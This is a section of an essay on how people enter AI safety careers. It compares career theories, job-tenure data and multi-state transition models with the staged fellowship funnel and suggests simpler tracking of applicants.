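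*Bounded or boundaryless?*, a qualitative study of pharmacists, found that several kinds of boundary shaped their careers. It concluded that the debate had focused too narrowly on moves between employers. Pharmacists are a good test case because their licence lets them change employers easily but discourages them from leaving the occupation. The results may not apply to work that doesn't require a licence, such as most AI safety research.

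In *Against boundarylessness*, Johnsen objects to the way the term "boundaryless career" celebrates flexibility, and proposes "liminal career" instead, where "liminal" means on a threshold or in between. The phrase suits someone living from one short grant to the next, because that arrangement brings both freedom and insecurity. A theory that describes only the freedom is a poor basis for advising such a person about money.

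### Whether stable jobs have disappeared

Rodrigues and Guest compared claims about boundaryless careers with economists' research on job stability and concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that the traditional career had collapsed. Later data mostly support their conclusion, although the results depend on how researchers ask the question.

*Job tenure in Western Europe, 1993–2021* (Goulart and Oesch, 2024) uses two large surveys to measure how long employees in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and the UK had been with their current employer. The average was about 11 years at both the beginning and the end of the period. About half of employees had been in their jobs for at least ten years, and this share hardly changed either.

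The average is stable, but Goulart and Oesch find a change when they divide people by age. The table uses the larger of their two surveys.

| Age | Average years with employer, 1993 | Average years with employer, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 29 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 30 to 39 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| 40 to 49 | 13.2 | 11.3 |
| 50 to 64 | 18.2 | 18.7 |

In every age group under 50, workers had on average spent less time with their employer in 2021 than workers of the same age had in 1993. The overall average stayed up because the workforce had aged. People aged 50 to 64, who have the longest tenures, made up 22% of the sample in 1993 and 40% in 2021. If the age mix had not changed since 1993, the 2021 average would have been about 10 years.

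St-Denis and Hollister found a clearer decline in Canada. Adjusted for age, education, marital status and unemployment, men's average tenure fell by about a year and a half from 1990 to 2015. Women's tenure rose by nearly two years during the 1980s and 1990s, probably because fewer mothers left work for long periods. Combining men and women would have hidden both changes.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Goulart and Oesch prefer the unadjusted figures because they are asking whether long jobs have become rare, and those jobs have not. St-Denis and Hollister ask whether a typical person's career has become less stable. Career theories are about the second question, so the adjusted figures are a better test of them. Those figures give the boundaryless career some support.

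This support is limited, though. Young Europeans now study for longer, so a 30-year-old has had less time to work for any employer, which would shorten tenure even if firms treated their staff as before. Tenure also doesn't show whether people left by choice. St-Denis and Hollister note that layoffs in Canada have become less common overall, which suggests that more people may be choosing to leave, but they call for further research.

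Accounts of the boundaryless career also exaggerate how stable careers used to be. EBRI's *Employee Tenure Trends, 1983–2016* finds that most American workers did not have a long-term career job even in the early 1980s. In 1983, only 23% of workers aged 55 to 59 had been with the same employer for at least 25 years, and by 2016 the figure had fallen to 19%. In January 2026 the typical American worker had been with their employer for 4.1 years, slightly longer than in January 2024.

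Surveys of current jobs can make work look more stable than it feels to someone looking for a job. In an office with ten posts, for example, five people might stay for 20 years while the other five posts change hands every year. A survey of the staff on any given day would accurately show half of them in long jobs. But the office would hire 105 people over the 20 years, and only five of them would stay.

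Tenure data miss some career moves. Goulart and Oesch exclude self-employed people, so an independent researcher would not appear in their results. They also treat people who change positions within the same employer as having stayed, which would include an Anthropic product engineer reassigned to security. These surveys therefore cannot show whether people now change occupation or specialism more often without changing employer.

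### The protean career

Douglas Hall, an American management scholar, introduced the idea of the protean career in 1976. He named it after Proteus, a Greek sea god who could change his shape. In a protean career, the person rather than the employer directs the career, and judges success by their own values rather than by salary or rank.

A protean career differs from a boundaryless one because the term describes an attitude rather than a pattern of movement. Someone can have a protean career while staying with one employer for 30 years, if they want to stay and keep directing their own development. Someone who changes jobs every two years because recruiters keep calling, without asking what they want to do, does not have a protean career.

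Later work with Jon Briscoe separated the attitude into two parts. A self-directed person manages their own career, and a values-driven person judges success by their own standards. People can have one without the other. An engineer who carefully plans every move to earn as much as their friends is self-directed but not values-driven.

Hall predicted that people with both qualities would adapt better to change and feel more successful. He advised them to learn what they value and to get good at learning new things, since any particular skill may stop being useful. Vael Gates, who created a new job and later handed over two organisations, fits the description well.

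Researchers usually measure the protean attitude with questionnaires, and people who score high tend to report more satisfaction with their careers. This may be partly because a satisfying career encourages the attitude. A person with savings, good health and several job offers is freer to follow their values, and probably feels more in control as a result. Hall's theory predicts that, of two people with the same resources, the more protean one will do better over time. A study that found no such difference would be strong evidence against the theory.

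Measuring success by satisfaction also favors the theory, because people can count as more successful just by lowering their own standards. Researchers should therefore also record outcomes that don't depend on attitude, such as how long someone was out of work and whether they got the kind of job they were looking for.

Protean career theory, like boundaryless career theory, offers little insight into people who can't get the work their values lead them to seek. rmoehn was highly self-directed but still could not afford to go to AI Safety Camp.

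## Comparing the routes with the staged funnel

The routes into AI safety work differ most in what started them and who paid for them. The table gives the usual pattern for each, though some people belong in two rows. Bengio, for example, is a professor who changed direction after ChatGPT came out.

| Route | What people brought | Trigger | Stages skipped | Who paid | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
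| Machine-learning engineers | Programming and machine-learning skills | A contact, a vacancy or worry that grew at work | Introductory course, often the fellowship too | Employers, or savings while retraining | Finding time to retrain |
| Self-taught and independent researchers | Technical training and original ideas | Reading or private research | Introductory course and junior job | Savings or another job, then small grants | Short grants and little feedback |
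| Professors | Research methods, a salary and a reputation | Progress in AI that made old arguments urgent | All of them | Universities, foundations and donors | Students and grants tied to the old subject |
| People who switched after a capability shock | Varied; Hinton brought fame | A release such as ChatGPT | Little evidence | Little evidence | Turning concern into a job |
| Experienced professionals from outside AI | Management, communications, finance or policy skills | Concern about AI, sometimes with a layoff | Research fellowships | Savings, part-time work and a few grants | No references from inside the field |
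| People who returned or changed roles | Knowledge of the field | More free time, the end of a project or a better-suited role | Varied; some went back to early stages | Day jobs, new employers and grants | Lack of money |

Recruitment programmes started few of these moves. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* similarly argues that a transition grant can pay for a mid-career professional's move, but something else has to prompt it. Savings, day jobs and ordinary employers also covered much of the cost of these moves, so a funder that counts only its own grants will underestimate the cost of bringing someone into the field.

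### One main entrance

Olsson wrote to an acquaintance at OpenAI, Nathan filled in a form on Goodfire's website, and Anthropic reassigned 150 engineers to security and related work. A map of courses and fellowships leaves out all of these routes. A rough estimate from Clay's data is that slightly more than half the field entered without any of nine main fellowships. This also counts against the assumption, though the true share could be very different.

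However, all eleven researchers in Nonlinear's interviews were familiar with effective altruism or the rationalist community, and Renn found her job through an adviser at 80,000 Hours. Several of the separate routes lead into the same small network. But Nonlinear's interviews are more likely to have reached people in that network.

Education researchers in the United States have tested a similar assumption on far more people. In the traditional pipeline, future scientists and engineers show an early interest in the career and take calculus in high school. *The (STEM)2 Network* cites a finding that only 23% of STEM professionals had done both, while 61% had done one and 16% neither. Other routes therefore exist, but these figures don't show whether they work as often as the traditional one.

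### A fixed order of stages

Bajgar took a job, then a fellowship, then began a doctorate. One mid-career grantmaker went through the early stages almost backwards. They applied for a job at Coefficient Giving after seeing it advertised on LinkedIn, and a former classmate who worked there sent them links to career advice. They explored those links only after their application was rejected, and eventually completed a BlueDot course.

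Stephen Casper came closer to the expected order, as did Scott Emmons, another of Nonlinear's interviewees. Emmons studied mathematics and computer science, became interested in AI safety through *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours, and went on to a PhD at Berkeley.

The second half of the assumption, that missing a stage makes the next one harder, has better support. Outsiders often lack the references and vocabulary that a fellowship would have given them. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, nine candidates said they did not know which signals employers looked for. One was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what kind of project would count.

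People usually lack something a stage provides rather than the stage itself, and they can sometimes get it elsewhere. The urban planner, for example, got his references from short contracts and unpaid work. The fellowships also don't form a single sequence. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that similar fellowships, such as MATS and Astra, may want different people, so someone rejected by one could suit the other.

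How much the order of the stages matters probably depends on the job. *The bachelor's to Ph.D. STEM pipeline no longer leaks more women* argues that the pipeline metaphor is misleading for the years before a bachelor's degree but may fit the years after a PhD. Many students who did not plan to study science earn a science degree, but someone with a humanities PhD has almost no chance of a tenure-track job in physics. A few AI safety jobs have similarly strict entry requirements, such as government jobs that require a security clearance or a law degree, while communications and operations jobs have hardly any.

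### Entrants at the start of their careers

The urban planner was 57 when he began his search, Hinton was 75 when he left Google, and the 18 professionals in the recent interviews averaged 15 years' experience. MATS says its successful applicants range from undergraduates to people working in industry.

Even so, most survey respondents were young. Emmons and Dan Hendrycks, who also spoke to Nonlinear, both chose their direction in their first year of university. Hendrycks chose AI over quantitative trading after someone suggested it.

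The assumption is partly self-fulfilling. Programmes that recruit through student groups will mostly find students, and a survey of their alumni will then show that entrants are young. The assumption does the most harm in recruiting for senior operations jobs, because few university students have the experience to fill them.

### Progress in one direction

Gates twice handed over an organisation they had founded, Duleba left a management job to study mathematics, and about a quarter of MATS's applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. A funnel does not represent any of these moves, although all of these people were still in the field or trying to join it.

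Research on students has the same blind spot. *Inside the STEM pipeline* argues that a focus on "leaks" has led researchers to neglect students who stay in science but change their planned career, and that these students may outnumber those who leave.

The best direct test of a pipeline is *Mapping scientists' career trajectories in the survey of doctorate recipients* (2023), in which Edwards, Acheson-Field and colleagues studied 9,075 people who received STEM doctorates in the United States between 2000 and 2008. They recorded each person's position at graduation, three to five years later, and seven to nine years later, and compared these careers with the academic pipeline, in which a new PhD takes an academic job or a postdoctoral post and moves on to a tenure-track position.

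| Career over the first seven to nine years | Share of PhDs |
|---|---|
| Never entered the pipeline | 39% |
| Started in the pipeline and left | 29% |
| Stayed in the pipeline | 21% |
| Moved onto the tenure track from outside it | 11% |

Of the 2,647 people who held tenure-track jobs at the end, 841 (32%) had come from outside the pipeline. The true share may be lower, because Edwards and colleagues counted anyone without a job at graduation as outside the pipeline, even if they found an academic post a month later.

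The same figures also support the pipeline, since 68% of those in tenure-track jobs had followed it, but only about a fifth of everyone with a PhD had done so. The AI safety funnel may likewise seem to work when judged by its alumni, while most careers in the field follow other routes, but nobody has collected the data to check.

### Departure as loss

Rachel left to work as a web developer and later founded a conference, and rmoehn gave up on research but was helping to run AI Safety Camp within the year. Other departures look permanent, such as that of the MATS alumnus who said the fellowship had made them feel they did not belong.

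Other professions see some of the people who have left as potential returners. North Carolina expects to be short of about 12,500 registered nurses in 2033. In *How has RN Retention in North Carolina Changed over Time?*, Spencer, Joshi and colleagues (2025) list bringing back nurses who have left as one way to address the shortage, along with training new nurses and keeping current ones.

People who come back to a field may also stay in it. *Workforce participation among international medical graduates* linked annual records of 200,046 doctors in England's National Health Service from 1991 to 2004. Some doctors took breaks from work and returned, and later spells of work were no shorter than first ones, as far as the records could show. But doctors have a licence and many years of training to draw them back, so they are probably more likely to return than a disappointed AI safety researcher.

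### Two invented examples

Two simple calculations show how much these assumptions can distort a plan. All the numbers are invented, except for one figure borrowed from BlueDot.

Suppose 100 people start AI safety jobs in a year. Forty of them took a course that had 1,000 graduates, and the other 60 never took it. A manager who assumes everyone enters through the course would divide the 100 hires by the 1,000 graduates and get a conversion rate of 10%. At that rate, doubling the course to 2,000 graduates would produce 200 hires.

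But only 40 of the 1,000 graduates got jobs, so the real conversion rate is 4%. Doubling the course would raise those 40 hires to 80, and adding the other 60 would give a total of 140. If employers had only 120 vacancies, the total would stop at 120.

The total would reach even 140 only if the course had caused all 40 hires. BlueDot took credit for only about 19% of the people who entered the field after its 2022 course. At that rate, the invented course would have caused about eight of its 40 hires, and doubling it would bring the total to only 108. Yet 80 of those 108 could have taken the course, because more of the people who would have entered the field anyway would now take it first.

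The second example is about people who leave. Suppose that 100 people have left the field, that 10% of those still away return each year, and that everyone who returns stays. The number back after a given number of years is:

people back = 100 × (1 − 0.9^years)

That gives 10 people after one year, 19 after two, 27 after three, 34 after four and about 41 after five. A survey after one year would count at least 90 people as still away, and more if it missed part-time or unpaid work. A manager who treated all of them as lost would be wrong about roughly a third, who would return within the next four years.

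The result depends heavily on the return rate, which nobody has measured for AI safety. If only 2% returned each year, about 10 people would be back after five years, and the one-year survey would be nearly right. The chance of returning might also fall as people settle into other work. If it started at 10% and fell by two percentage points each year, about 27 would be back after five years.

### A multi-state model

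A multi-state model can represent returns, sideways moves and late entry. Each person is in exactly one state at any time, and there is a probability of moving from each state to each other state within a year. For AI safety, the states could be "outside the field", "studying", "independent", "employed" and "away", where "away" means someone has left but might return.

The careers in earlier sections include several moves that a strict funnel rules out.

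| From | To | Example | Does a strict funnel allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | Employed | Ziegler joining OpenAI | Yes |
| Outside | Employed | Nathan joining Goodfire | No, because it skips every stage |
| Employed | Studying | Duleba leaving communications | No |
| Independent | Away | rmoehn giving up research | Only as a permanent loss |
| Away | Employed | Rachel founding The Curve | No |

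A funnel is therefore a special case of this model in which the probability of every backward move is zero and leaving is permanent. In the strictest version, the probability of skipping a stage is also zero.

The simplest way to estimate each probability is to count people:

chance of moving from A to B = people in A this year who are in B next year ÷ everyone in A this year

If 50 people are independent this year and 15 of them have safety jobs next year, the estimated chance of moving from independent work to a safety job is 30%. *Analysis of Professional Trajectories using Disconnected Self-Organizing Maps* (2015) uses this method with five groups of workers, and finds that in most groups more than half the people were still in the same group at the next survey. To predict how many people will be employed next year, a researcher multiplies the number of people in each state, including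 those already employed, by their chance of being employed next year, and adds up the results.

This requires records of the same people at two or more dates, including those who left the field and those rejected by programmes. Richards (2024), for example, reports how many early MATS alumni were employed and how many were independent, but not how many had moved between the two groups.

The sample also has to be large, because there are 20 possible moves between five states. With only 50 independent researchers, the estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and rarer moves would be even harder to measure.

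Probabilities can also change over time. *Dynamical Equilibrium, trajectories study in an economical system* (2007) follows workers over three consecutive years each and finds that one fixed set of probabilities could not describe the labour market from 1990 to 2002, so it estimates a separate set for every year. AI safety would probably need yearly estimates too, because the closure of a large fund or the release of a new model could change everyone's prospects.

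The basic version of the model also makes the Markov assumption, that a person's next move depends only on their present state. This is doubtful for AI safety, since someone who left last month with a good reference is surely more likely to return than someone who left ten years ago after a series of rejections. In *A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities*, Maltzahn, Hoff and colleagues (2021) explain that when the assumption fails, the standard method can still estimate the share of people in each state, but its estimates of the chances of moving between states are no longer reliable.

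One remedy is to choose a starting date and state, and use only the later records of people who were in that state on that date. For example, a researcher studying what happens to people who were away in 2026 would follow only them. This leaves a much smaller sample, so Maltzahn and colleagues restrict the records only for moves where a person's history clearly matters, and use everyone's records for the rest. They applied their method to sick leave and work in a Norwegian birth cohort.

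Workforce researchers have used multi-state models for similar questions. *The influence of chronic diseases and poor working conditions* tracks older Dutch employees as they move between paid work, involuntary exit such as unemployment, voluntary exit such as early retirement, and death. Because the model uses monthly tax records and accounts for returns to work, it can estimate how many years people will spend in paid work between ages 50 and 66. A study that stopped at each person's first exit would miss any later years of work.

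*Causal inference in multi-state models* resembles a fellowship evaluation even more closely. It covers 1,145 people who took part in work rehabilitation in Norway and treats returning to work as one of several possible moves, because some people later go back on sick leave. A fellowship's alumni can likewise get a safety job, lose it when a grant ends and find another. But the Norwegian researchers had national benefit records, and the NHS researchers could match each doctor by registration number. AI safety has no equivalent of either, and LinkedIn profiles are a poor substitute.

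### In defence of funnels

Many people with unusual careers still went through a fellowship or something similar. Wentworth attended MIRI's summer programme after five years as a data scientist, and Saunders did so after working at Google. Both men evidently thought the programme was worth their time, though neither case shows that it was necessary.

Fellowships also supply some of what outsiders say they lack. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 24 people named professional connections as a benefit of the fellowship and 21 named a reference from their mentor. The respondents were unusually successful, so these results probably overstate what a typical fellow gains. Employers also seem to value programmes, though. For *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) and a colleague asked leaders of AI safety organisations how people could best improve their skills,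 and several named the same few programmes.

There is also a historical argument for the staged funnel. *How did the AI safety talent pipeline come to work so well* argues that a community was ready to train newcomers when AI suddenly attracted more attention because people had built courses, student groups and fellowships before 2022. This is plausible, since nobody could have set up a good fellowship in a few weeks after ChatGPT. But it doesn't follow that a different mix, with more places for experienced professionals, would have done worse.

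The most practical defence of the staged funnel is that a programme can change only the stages it runs. MATS can shorten its application form, drop a coding test or give more weight to references, but it can't make an engineer at Google write to an old friend at OpenAI. A funnel that covers only MATS's own applicants is the right tool for decisions like these. A manager can also use one to help people the programme turns away. The grantmaker who found BlueDot after a rejection suggested that employers put links to courses and career advice in their rejection letters, and some organisations already do.

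A simple model is also easier to check. A four-stage funnel has three conversion rates, and a programme can compare each one with the next year's results. A five-state model has 20 probabilities. Even if MATS surveyed all 72 respondents to its 2024 survey again a year later, it would have fewer than four people per probability on average. Estimates from so few people would mostly reflect chance, so a manager might do better with a funnel whose faults are well known.

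Researchers in other fields accept the same compromise. *A Stochastic Model for the Analysis of Demographic Risk* (2011) predicts how many people will join a profession's pension fund by modelling their progress through university and professional training. The full model has more steps than the available statistics cover, so the published version merges some steps.

AI safety programmes could start by sorting people into three states: working in the field, trying to enter it and doing something else. They would then have only six moves between states to estimate, including the return of people who have left. A yearly survey of all past applicants would supply the data.
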